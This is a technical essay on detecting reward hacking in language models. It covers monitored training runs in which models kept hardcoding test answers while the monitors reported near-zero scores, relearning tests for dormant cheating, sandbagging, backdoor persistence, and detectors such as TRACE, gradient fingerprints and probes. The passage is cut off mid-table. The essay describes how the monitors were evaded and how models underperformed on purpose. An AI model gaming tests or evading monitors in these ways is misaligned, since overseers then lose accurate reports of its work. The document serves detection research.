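A single agreement figure is a weak substitute for the two error rates. Khalifa and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 75% of one model's programs after fine-tuning and on 96% after further training by trial and error, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.71 to 0.65.

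### Two outcomes behind the same score

Zhou and Tao compared monitor scores with direct measurements of behavior in nine monitored training runs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 short Python problems, using GRPO with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). Each problem had one visible test, which determined most of the reward, and two held-out tests, which supplied the labels. The model had to write at least 40 words of reasoning before its program. In a run without a monitor, 98% of the final outputs passed the visible test and failed a held-out one. People reviewed 126 cheating outputs from this run and classed 82% as hardcoding the visible answer.

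Zhou and Tao then screened four possible monitors on 256 outputs from that run, half of them cheats. A probe passed with an AUROC of 0.775, as did two scores based on how early the model settles on its answer, with AUROCs of 0.751 and 0.732. The fourth, a language model reading the transcript, reached only 0.505, no better than guessing, so they did not train against it.

The early-settling scores come from an auditing method that Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Commitment Latency*. They cut off a model's reasoning at various points, made it answer at once, and counted how often this answer matched its original final answer. On 50 school mathematics problems, the model typically settled after 73% of its reasoning, but after only 3% when the prompt gave away the answer. A model should likewise be able to produce a program almost immediately if the program just copies a visible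 answer. Shen and colleagues state that the method detects early settling, which is not the same as detecting cheating.

Zhou and Tao used the score as a penalty during training. One version combined five cut points, and the other used a single cut a quarter of the way through the reasoning. They did three runs with each monitor, changing only the random seed, and labeled 128 outputs from the end of each run.

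| Monitor | Run | Median early-settling score | Passed the visible test | Cheated | Honest share of passing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 0% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 57.8% | 15.6% | 73.0% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 94.5% | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five cuts | 3 | 0 | 91.4% | 88.3% | 3.4% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One cut | 2 | 0 | 43.8% | 13.3% | 69.6% |
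| One cut | 3 | 0 | 43.8% | 9.4% | 78.6% |
| Probe | 1 to 3 | 1 | 96.1–97.7% | 95.3–96.9% | 0.8% |

The monitor's median score was zero in all six runs that trained against it, although the model cheated in 9 to 16% of outputs in three of them, which Zhou and Tao call mixed, and in 88 to 94% in the other three. The average scores didn't reliably show which runs cheated more either. Among the one-cut runs, the one that cheated most had the lowest average score, at 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the others.

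The score missed the cheating because it measured when the model settled on an answer, and the penalty favored settling later. A model could settle later and still end with a hardcoded program. The cheating programs were short enough for the forced answers to reproduce, so a length limit does not explain the scores of zero. Honest programs could instead score low because the score counted a match only if two programs were identical apart from spacing, and a correct solution can usually be written in many ways.

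### A probe read at the wrong position

The probe had done best in the screening, yet all three runs that used it cheated almost as much as the unmonitored run. In the training log, the probe's score was already about one billionth at the first recorded step and stayed there, so the models had not learned to evade it during training.

In the screening, Zhou and Tao read the activations at the end of the program. During training, the software first added a fixed question about whether the model had responded truthfully, with the answer "Yes", and read the activations after that. The probe gave nearly the same score to everything at this position, so it carried no information from the start. The AUROC of 0.775 was measured at the screening position, which training never used.

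This kind of fault is easy to find. Before training, a developer can run known cheats and known honest outputs through the exact code that will compute the penalty, and check that the scores differ. An evaluator who arrives later can look at the earliest scores in the log. If they were already as low as they could go while the model was cheating, later low scores are not evidence of what training did.

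Reading the probe afterwards at the original position gave scores with a usable range, but they still did not show which runs cheated more. One run that mostly cheated averaged 0.25, lower than the 0.54 average of one of the mixed runs.

### Less cheating or less competence

A model can also cheat less because it has become worse at passing tests, whether honestly or by cheating. Zhou and Tao discarded and repeated one run that had a cheating rate of zero and whose outputs had the right format but never passed the visible test. In their mixed runs, 44 to 58% of outputs passed the visible test, compared with 91 to 98% in the runs that mostly cheated, so some of the difference in cheating might have come from failing the test more often.

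To separate the two, they looked only at outputs that passed the visible test:

honest share = h / (h + d)

The honest share is h/(h + d), where h is the share of all outputs that pass every test and d is the share that pass the visible test but fail a held-out one. If a model only fails more often, h and d shrink in proportion and the honest share does not change. The honest share was 70 to 79% in the mixed runs and at most 3.4% in the cheating runs. This gap is far too large to blame on small samples. Among programs that passed the visible test, 44 of 56 were honest in the run with the least cheating, compared with 4 of 117 in the cheating run with the highest honest share.

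Zhou and Tao also read 30 randomly chosen failures from each mixed run. Of these 90 outputs, 88 were flawed attempts at a general solution, and 2 were empty or malformed. These models were mostly trying to solve the problems but often failed.

The same calculation makes the mixed runs look less reassuring. In the best of them, cheats made up 9.4% of all outputs but 21% of the programs that passed the visible test. Across the three runs, the rate among passing programs was 21 to 30%. A user who keeps only the programs that pass would see this higher rate, so both rates are worth reporting.

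The honest share does not show how much ability the model has kept, because it leaves out every failure. Wong and colleagues measured ability separately by testing each model with the loophole closed and comparing it with the model trained without the loophole. They also counted a run as a failure if its rate of correct answers during training fell below half the starting model's, even if the model had stopped using the loophole.

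### What the nine runs leave open

"Mixed" means only that by the end of training at step 120, the share of outputs passing the held-out tests had never stayed below 10% for five steps in a row. One of the cheating runs did not meet that criterion until step 96, so a mixed run might also have met it with more training. Zhou and Tao chose the criterion after seeing the results, although eight other versions of it sorted the runs the same way. They do not say that the mixed runs were under control, and all three still cheated.

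Three runs per monitor are enough to show that the same score can accompany both outcomes, but too few to estimate how often each occurs or to tell which monitor works better. Even if the model had cheated in all three runs with one monitor and in none with another, a standard significance test would give p = 0.1. Only one run was unmonitored, and every run used the same weak KL penalty and a task in which the cheat was easy to find.

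The labels are also uncertain. With only two held-out tests per problem, a program that hardcodes enough cases could count as honest. Zhou and Tao did not examine the passing programs from the mixed runs as closely as they examined the baseline's cheats. In one run where the model mostly cheated, 86 of the 113 suspected cheats did not hardcode the visible answer, and nobody has established what they were. Some may be ordinary bugs, which would make that run's true cheating rate lower than 88%. The experiment also did not test whether cheating in the mixed runs would rise again under other conditions.

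## Testing whether the behavior can be brought back

Suppose direct measurement finds almost no cheating in the trained coding model. To find out whether the behavior is lost or only dormant, it makes sense to test different prompts before trying to retrain the model. Prompt tests take less compute, and a model that cheats again after a change of wording has not lost the behavior.

### New tasks and familiar settings

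The simplest test is to vary the tasks. An evaluator might give the coding model harder problems, another programming language, or a project that keeps its tests in a different place, and apply the same behavioral label as before. The comparison model that never cheated should get the same tasks, because some prompts, such as one that insists on passing every test, could lead almost any model to cheat.

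Tests that resemble the original training can reveal behavior that ordinary tests miss. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without a warning, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The harmful answers almost disappeared on the usual test questions. But when a system prompt told the model to put its answer inside a Python string, as in a coding task, 0.41% of answers were harmful, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave none. At a rate of 0.41%, an evaluator needs about 730 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

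The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the chat and the insecure code in one dataset. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were harmful, but the coding prompt raised the rate to 22.3%. A topic, like a format, can act as a cue. After training on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers about making a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

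Tests on control models showed that the cues alone were not enough to produce the behavior. In one experiment, the training data included requests for insecure code to use in teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on those requests gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time to a test prompt about preparing class materials, while models trained on secure code almost never did. Cues can also work in unexpected ways. Some models trained under a fixed system prompt misbehaved when the test prompt gave the opposite instruction.

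For the coding model, the evaluator would therefore use the same prompt layout, tools and visible tests as in the monitored training run. The evaluator would also try telling the model not to hardcode answers, in case mentioning hardcoding triggers it.

### Examples in the prompt

A stronger test puts a few solved problems in the prompt, each with a cheating solution, and then asks for a new program. But capable models tend to continue whatever pattern the prompt contains, so the examples may teach the behavior instead of reviving it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model that translates single words from French. Asking it to act as a professional translator is a fair test of its existing ability, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

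Even a short prompt can contain enough information to specify many of a test's answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an earlier test in which a computer search had found 100-token prompts that restored a model's supposedly forgotten biology knowledge. A prompt of that length can encode about 1,500 bits, and specifying 55% of the answers to the test's roughly 1,300 questions takes only about 1,430. To test whether this could happen in practice, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small model on the test's answers and searched for a prompt that worked well with that copy. The same prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

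An evaluator can control for this by giving the same examples to the model that never cheated. If both models start hardcoding after three examples, the examples taught the behavior. If only the suspect model does, the behavior was probably dormant.

Failure to bring the behavior back by prompting is only weak evidence that the model has lost it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, and classified only one of the five correctly.

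### The relearning test

The strongest of these tests retrains the suspect model on a few instances of the behavior and measures how fast the behavior returns. Researchers developed this test, called relearning, mainly for machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge or abilities from a trained model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes relearning as a frequently used check in that field.

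1. Train a control from the same original model, on the same problems, but with the loophole closed so that cheating never earns reward. Check that the control and the suspect model both start with a low cheating rate.
2. Collect a small set of cheating programs for problems that will not appear in the test.
3. Make copies of both models and retrain them on 10, 20, 50, 100 or more of these programs, using the same order and settings for both.
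4. Give every copy the same new problems, with no encouragement to cheat, and label the results without using the monitor.
5. Repeat this with several random seeds and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each example moves the weights). For each model, keep the learning rate that brings the behavior back fastest.
6. Plot the cheating rate against the number of examples, and find where each curve crosses a level chosen in advance, such as 50%.

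The numbers in this table are invented to show what a clear result would look like.

| Cheating examples seen | Suspect model | Control that never cheated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 28% | 2% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% |
| 100 | 81% | 14% |
| 400 | 90% | 50% |

The suspect model shows the behavior in 50% of its outputs after 20 examples, while the control needs 400 examples to reach that rate. Each rate is measured on 128 outputs. After 20 examples, the 95% Wilson intervals are 41 to 59% for the suspect model and 1 to 8% for the control, so the small sample does not explain the gap. The behavior was dormant, since the suspect model needed far fewer examples than the control. If the control had reached 50% after 25 examples, the suspect model's curve would have been almost no evidence of dormancy.

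Retraining can give misleading results if the examples differ from ordinary outputs in some irrelevant way. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a handful of good examples seemed to stop models from misbehaving almost at once, but the length of the responses in the training data largely explained this. The cheating programs should therefore be about as long as honest ones. Retraining another set of copies on honest programs of the same length and format would show whether the cheating returns even without cheating examples.

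The test is useful even if no user will ever retrain the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some tests that alter a model's weights or activations correlates with the success of prompt-based tests left out of the analysis. If a model relearns a behavior quickly, there may therefore be untried prompts that would also bring it back.

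### Why the control is essential

Retraining can create the behavior it is supposed to detect. Feng and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions about 200 fictitious authors. They used Phi-1.5, a model released before anyone had invented the authors, so its training data could not have included them. Training it on questions about some of the authors still made it significantly better at the remaining questions. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in a model that was supposed to have lost its knowledge of the authors might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was still there.

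An early experiment shows how a control helps. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them not to include plot twists (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*). The control was a model whose original training data contained no stories with twists. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists. The table compares the control with one of the fine-tuned models that wrote twists at the same rate before this last step.

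| Share of stories with a twist | Before | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained not to write them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists in original training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 3,000 steps the control wrote twists at least as often as the other model, so the final rate alone doesn't show what either model had kept. The rates at earlier steps are more informative, but nearly all the percentages Jain and colleagues report are multiples of one sixteenth. Each probably comes from only about 16 stories, so a gap between 56% and 31% could be chance. Their measurements of training loss, or prediction error, are stronger evidence. The models that had once learned twists reached a low loss within 30 to 300 steps, and the controls never matched it.

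Jain and colleagues attribute the fast return to a "wrapper", their term for a small change that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing ability. In one case, they fine-tuned a model that could count the letter *a* to count *b* instead, using strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model mostly went on counting *a* and added one. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the original count. Similarly, training against a monitor might leave a coding model's readiness to cheat largely in place and add only a small change that suppresses it.

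### Evidence from unlearning

Later work on unlearning tested whether such hidden abilities also survive in larger models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, pointed out that a relearning time means little without a baseline. They avoided the problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. The year of one historical event, for instance, gives little help in guessing the year of another, so any improvement on the untested facts must come from knowledge the model still had. They measured

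recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Researchers retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. As a check, they gave a model the same kind of retraining on some of a set of random birthdays it had never seen. It got at most 31.2% of multiple-choice questions about the remaining birthdays right, so the retraining had taught it little about them.

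This design works better for separate facts than for cheating. A model can learn from one hardcoded program how to hardcode any other, so no set of cheating examples is independent of the test problems. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method does not cover abilities such as coding. For these, the evaluator still needs a control that never had the behavior.

Knowledge that a model learns late may be easier to remove. When Deeb and Roger first taught the birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three methods. A cheating habit that arises in a short training run might also be easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. But late learning alone doesn't show that a behavior is gone. When Deeb and Roger deliberately hid the birthdays by confining the learning and the unlearning to different layers, retraining brought accuracy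 from 35% back to 83%.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared models that behaved almost identically before retraining. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's output probabilities in both languages until the two nearly matched. When both models were trained on Korean again, the formerly bilingual one improved much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, improved about as slowly as the control. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division. Two models can give almost the same answers and still differ greatly in how quickly they learn an ability when retrained, so measuring their answers more precisely would not replace the relearning test.

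This result also suggests that when nobody has trained a control, a new model trained from random weights to copy the suspect model's outputs could serve as a rough substitute, although training one takes a lot of compute. It would work best if the suspect model shows almost none of the behavior, because a copy can pick up whatever remains. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, copies of a model that still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems resisted relearning less than copies of one that solved 1.3%.

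### Evidence from models that withhold an ability

Researchers can check whether a test finds dormant behaviors by running it on models known to contain them. Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models for this purpose. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Retraining on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, but multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

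Retraining by trial and error was less reliable. It restored most of the coding ability but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. A coding model that never cheats would have the same problem, so an evaluator should retrain it on examples of cheating. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

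Taylor and colleagues then tested the method on models built to mislead evaluators. In the second phase of their game, the investigating team could retrain the five models, and for each test it used a single correct solution written by a stronger model. This brought out the full ability of a model called Cedar, which had underperformed on many tests. A second model, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer-security tasks, and training it on other kinds of task did not reveal the problem. Training Oak on one of the security tasks would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time to try it. An evaluator should therefore draw the retraining examples from the tasks where the behavior is most likely.

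The same training also improved some honest models, by as much as 10 points on ordinary tests. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the example showed a winning sequence. Even Oak's gain was partly new learning, since its password raised its score by only 13 points. Because the team could not separate recovered ability from new learning, it classified only two of the five models correctly. A matched control for each model might have made the result clearer, but the only model the team knew to be honest was a weaker one.

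Password locks may also be easier to undo than other kinds of dormant behavior. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals could be harder to retrain. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations can undo a lock about as well as retraining.

### Evidence from removed backdoors

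A backdoor is a planted response to a trigger. For example, a small patch in the corner of a picture may make an image classifier give a label that an attacker chose. Developers can test whether they have removed a backdoor by showing the model images that contain the trigger and counting how often it gives the attacker's label.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took classifiers in which backdoor removal had made the attack's success rate very low. They retrained them for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. After two of the best removal methods, this retraining raised the success rate by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average. The rate stayed low in classifiers that had never had a backdoor and were retrained the same way, so the few triggered images had not simply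 taught the response anew.

One removal method did last. When the researchers fine-tuned some classifiers on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger, the backdoor did not return. Developers can rarely use this method because they seldom know the trigger.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar results for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. After the older removal methods, as few as 50 triggered examples restored a high success rate. After the study's own method, which removes the weight directions that carry the backdoor, the rate rose much more slowly as the number of examples increased to 500.

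### What a fast or slow return shows

| Suspect model | Control | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fast return | Slow | The behavior was dormant |
| Slow return | Slow | The behavior is lost, as far as the retraining methods tried can show |
| Fast return | Fast | The examples teach the behavior quickly, so the test cannot separate the models |
| Slower return than the control | Faster | The suspect model resists this retraining, or learns everything more slowly |

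If the behavior returns quickly during retraining, that shows the mechanism behind it survived, but not that the model was using it beforehand. In *Hidden not Deleted*, a small network kept a useful signal below the threshold at which it affected the output, and restoring one value from an earlier version partly exposed it. A coding model could likewise keep the mechanism for cheating while writing only honest programs. The relearning test therefore cannot replace directly measuring how often the model cheats now.

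A dormant behavior still matters if someone plans to train the model further, even on harmless data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that training a small, fully understood model on unrelated material could bring erased knowledge back. The weights moved almost directly back along the path the erasure took.

A slow return is harder to interpret, because the behavior might have returned faster with a different retraining set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared retraining on harmless sentences about the same topic as the forgotten material with retraining on sentences of similar grammatical form. After one unlearning run, training on the same-topic sentences recovered nothing even after many steps, while training on the similar-form sentences restored the forgotten words after a few. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually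 took fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. For the coding model, an evaluator might vary the programming language, the layout of the tests and the kind of cheat before accepting a slow return as evidence of loss.

Developers can also deliberately make a behavior slow to return. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes this delay the goal of unlearning. But such resistance may not last. Deeb and Roger tested a model designed to resist fine-tuning, and after a wide search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

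Slow relearning can still reflect real removal. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines chosen knowledge to a fixed set of parameters during the original training, so that developers can remove those parameters later. Models treated this way resisted retraining that reversed ordinary unlearning. To tell removal from a general resistance to training, an evaluator can teach the suspect model and the control a harmless new habit, such as an unusual way of naming variables. If the suspect model learns the habit at the normal speed but relearns cheating no faster than the control, the case for loss is much stronger.

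## Finding shortcuts when the written reasoning looks clean

Measuring a behavior directly requires a label that shows whether it occurred, and some tasks don't have one. A coding problem may have no held-out tests, and a math problem's answer key doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer or found it in the prompt. If the chain of thought no longer mentions cheating and the monitor flags nothing, the evaluator needs a signal that the monitor did not use.

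An evaluator who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it by changing the input it relies on. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a model with 1 billion parameters to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. It answered 98% correctly with hints and 38% without, which showed that it was relying on them. Planting a wrong hint is a stricter test, because a model that copies it will give a wrong answer. For the coding model, the evaluator could put a wrong expected output in a visible test, which a correct program would fail and a hardcoded one would pass. These tests only work for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

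### How early the reward becomes available

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the task. Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs to earn the reward.

1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut its reasoning at several points.
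2. After each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Score the forced answers with the reward used in training. For mathematics, the researchers drew five answers at each cut and took the share that earned the reward. For coding, they usually drew one program and took the share of tests it passed.
4. Plot the reward against the share of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.
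5. Flag the response if its score is above the average for the model before this training.

Here is an invented example with cuts 20% apart.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reward, answer copied from the prompt | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The area is the spacing between cuts times the sum of the rewards, with the first and last counted at half:

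honest: 0.2 × (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.26

copied: 0.2 × (0.3 + 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.92

If the starting model averages 0.35, TRACE flags only the copied answer.

Unlike the early-settling score that Zhou and Tao used as a training penalty, TRACE counts any forced answer that earns the reward, not only those that match the model's original answer. For example, if a faulty grader accepts every negative number, TRACE counts forced answers of −3 and −22, which both exploit the fault even though they do not match.

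Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested that fault and three other loopholes. In a second mathematics setting, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In one coding setting, the prompt contained a solution that the model was told not to use, and in another, the grader accepted any program containing the word "else". To label the cheats, the researchers replaced correct hints with wrong ones or regraded the answers without the fault.

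The study compared TRACE with text monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning. The monitor for mathematics had 72 billion parameters and the one for coding had 32 billion. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cheats caught, and runs from 0 to 1. TRACE improved on the text monitors by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in coding. When a single 3-billion-parameter model answered problems with and without hints, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for the text monitor. In coding, TRACE scored only about 0.6, but the text monitor scored below 0.1.

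The text monitors had little evidence to work with. In one response, the model reasoned to 22 and then answered −22. Larger monitors did better, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was not much better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Cheating by stronger models was also harder to detect, because their reasoning read better.

### Honest early answers and late shortcuts

A model can get a high TRACE score without using a shortcut. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, describes models that have settled on a final answer but keep writing out reasoning. How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the task. Stopping the reasoning early cut up to 68% of the text with little loss of accuracy, so on those problems an honest model could earn the reward long before its reasoning ended. On multiple-choice questions, a model can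 also earn the reward early by guessing.

Training can also make a model write more than it needs on every problem, which raises all its scores. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring this by comparing the trained model's scores with the starting model's on problems that have no loophole. If the trained model scores 0.15 higher, the evaluator could raise the threshold by about 0.15. If the starting model already cheated on some problems, its average score, which sets the threshold, is too high and TRACE will miss cheats.

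The method can also miss shortcuts that take effort to use. When the researchers disguised a hint as a short calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, models took longer to learn to exploit it. They also had to write out the calculation, which made it easier for the large text monitor to catch them. A coding agent that hardcodes outputs only after several honest attempts have failed might also have a low TRACE score. And the method can't test a model that writes no reasoning, because there is nothing to cut. The smallest coding model wrote none when the grader accepted any program containing "else", so the researchers had to leave it out.

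TRACE may help find unknown loopholes. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare them, and it identified the disguised problem number. But they had already told the model that cheating cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so it had some help.

TRACE runs on the trained model itself and takes only its threshold from an earlier model. But the models in these experiments had learned to cheat with no monitor penalizing them. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalizing the TRACE score would teach models to cheat in ways that show only after the full reasoning. TRACE still provides a different kind of evidence about a model trained against a text monitor. However, a low score is much weaker evidence that a model isn't cheating if the model was trained against any early-answer score.

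### Gradient fingerprints

Another method examines how training on a response would change the model. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute the direction of that change, called the gradient, for each response without applying the update. They expect copying a hint and working out a solution to produce different gradient patterns, even if the two texts look alike.

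1. Choose the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Add a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to each of these layers. Compute g, the gradient of −log P(response | prompt) with respect to the adapters' parameters.
3. Multiply g by a fixed random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with K-means, a procedure that assigns each one to the nearer of two centers.
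5. Inspect the 16 responses closest to each center, and treat the cluster with more honest responses as the honest one. The researchers used a strong language model as the inspector.

Each response then gets a score between 0 and 1:

S = e^(−d_c) / (e^(−d_c) + e^(−d_h))

Here d_c and d_h are the squared distances from the fingerprint to the centers of the cheating and honest clusters. A response with d_c = 0.4 and d_h = 0.9 scores 0.62, so it is somewhat closer to the cheating cluster.

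The researchers tested models at several points during training. Besides mathematics and coding with hints, they used multiple-choice logic problems, where cheating meant reaching the right answer through unsound reasoning. The table gives approximate F1 scores.

| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
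| Mathematics, early in training | 0.67–0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

F1 is hard to interpret without knowing the share of cheats, since flagging every response would score 0.75 if 60% were cheats. The make-up of the clusters is more informative. In mathematics, the wrong-hint test showed that about 80% of responses in the honest cluster and about 35% in the cheating cluster were honest at the first two checkpoints. In coding, 55 to 59% of the honest cluster and about 9% of the cheating cluster were honest. The inspecting model had judged at least 94% of its coding examples from the honest cluster to be honest, so it was far too lenient. An evaluator can use the clusters to decide which responses to examine, but not to estimate the cheating rate r.

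The method also assumes that the responses fall into two groups of comparable size. When 92% of the mathematics responses were cheats, its F1 fell to 0.16, because K-means tends to divide the data more evenly. In Zhou and Tao's worst runs, the model cheated at about that rate. On the logic problems, a third cluster appeared later in training and also reduced accuracy. K-means would also split a completely honest model's responses in two, so finding two clusters is not evidence of cheating.

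Fingerprints are computed from the model under test, so they don't rely on an earlier detector that could go out of date. But someone still has to label the 32 inspected examples. The researchers did this using small inconsistencies in the reasoning, which training against a text monitor might remove. Where possible, the evaluator should label the examples by changing the hint or the tests instead. Fingerprints are also slow to compute, taking nearly three minutes per response even with only five layers.

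### Probes for cheating

Probes are much cheaper because they use activations the model computes anyway. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes one built from simple, artificial examples of code. The researchers averaged the activations for cheating examples and for honest ones, and took the difference:

direction = mean(h for cheating examples) − mean(h for honest examples)

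To see what this direction represented, they looked for internet passages that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing program that hid information it would need later. The direction is therefore not specific to code. But a model reading such a passage is not cheating, so a high probe score could mean only that the task mentions cheating. An evaluator can check for this by running the probe on honest solutions to problems that discuss gaming a test.

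Goodfire reports that its probes catch cheating that text monitors miss and generalize well beyond the data used to fit them. It found cheating in 50 to 96% of attempts by three large open models on three agent benchmarks. Its description of cheating includes not only copying a memorized solution but also recognizing an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A probe's measured accuracy depends on the definition behind its labels, and definitions vary widely. For example, *RH-Detect* (2026) had to reconcile eleven public datasets, each with its own labeling scheme.

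Jiang and colleagues used their labeled coding transcripts to build a probe that scores each piece of text as the model writes it. One version, MultiMax, averages the eight highest scores, so a short stretch of hardcoding can trigger the probe even in a long program. The attention version learns how much weight to give each piece. A person who checked 305 of the transcripts without seeing the language-model judge's verdicts agreed with the labels on 97% of them.

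On new problems, MultiMax averaged an AUROC of 0.987 at distinguishing cheating from honest attempts at the same problem. Adding simple features of the finished files raised this to 0.997. Those features alone reached 0.985, so most of the cheating was visible in the code. In the problems with read-only tests, 93% of cheating programs contained a comment naming the shortcut. Accuracy on such programs is weak evidence that MultiMax can detect concealed cheats.

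By contrast, Wang, Pham and colleagues found that a linear classifier fitted to activations reached an F1 of only about 0.5 on their mathematics problems. One likely reason is that a copied number looks the same as one the model worked out, whereas a hardcoded program contains the shortcut.

### Attempts and successes

A probe fitted only to successful cheats can learn to ignore failed ones, because its labels count them as negative examples, alongside honest failures.

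Jiang and colleagues trained the same detectors with attempt labels and with success labels. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, the activation-based detectors trained on attempts separated cheating from honest work with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.998, while those trained on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65. A figure below 0.5 means the detector usually gave cheating attempts lower scores than honest ones. Few of the successful cheats in the training data involved edited tests, but this did not explain the gap. When the researchers used only editable-test problems and the same number of positive examples, one type of probe still scored 0.94 with attempt labels and 0.44 with success labels.

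Khalifa and colleagues made the opposite choice and measured cheating only among programs that pass the visible tests. They argue that a program that fails has not exploited the reward, so it is not evidence about reward hacking. This works for studying how a model earned its reward, but a detector trained on passing programs could miss a model that still tries to cheat and fails.

### From prompted to trained-in cheating

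Most of Jiang and colleagues' examples came from prompts that permitted cheating. One told the agent to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", and the other stated that hardcoded answers counted as success. A probe could have learned to detect the effect of such prompts instead of the cheating.

To test whether the probes were just detecting the permission, the researchers removed it and reused the probes unchanged. With read-only tests, only 37 of 4,000 attempts involved cheating. At a threshold chosen to flag 1% of honest attempts in the original data, the detectors caught 70 to 87% of the 37 and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest attempts. With editable tests, cheating remained common, at 19.5% of attempts, and the detectors caught 76 to 96% of it. The probes were therefore not just detecting the permission, although 37 cheats are too few to estimate the read-only detection rate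 precisely.

Cheating learned in training is a harder test. The researchers took programs written by 4-billion-parameter models that had learned to cheat at short programming tasks, under a prompt that did not encourage cheating. They fed these programs through the original 8-billion-parameter model and applied its probes to the activations. The table compares this test with easier ones.

| Test | MultiMax AUROC | Attention AUROC |
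|---|---|---|
| New problems, same prompts | 0.987 | 0.982 |
| No permission to cheat, read-only tests | 0.978 | 0.993 |
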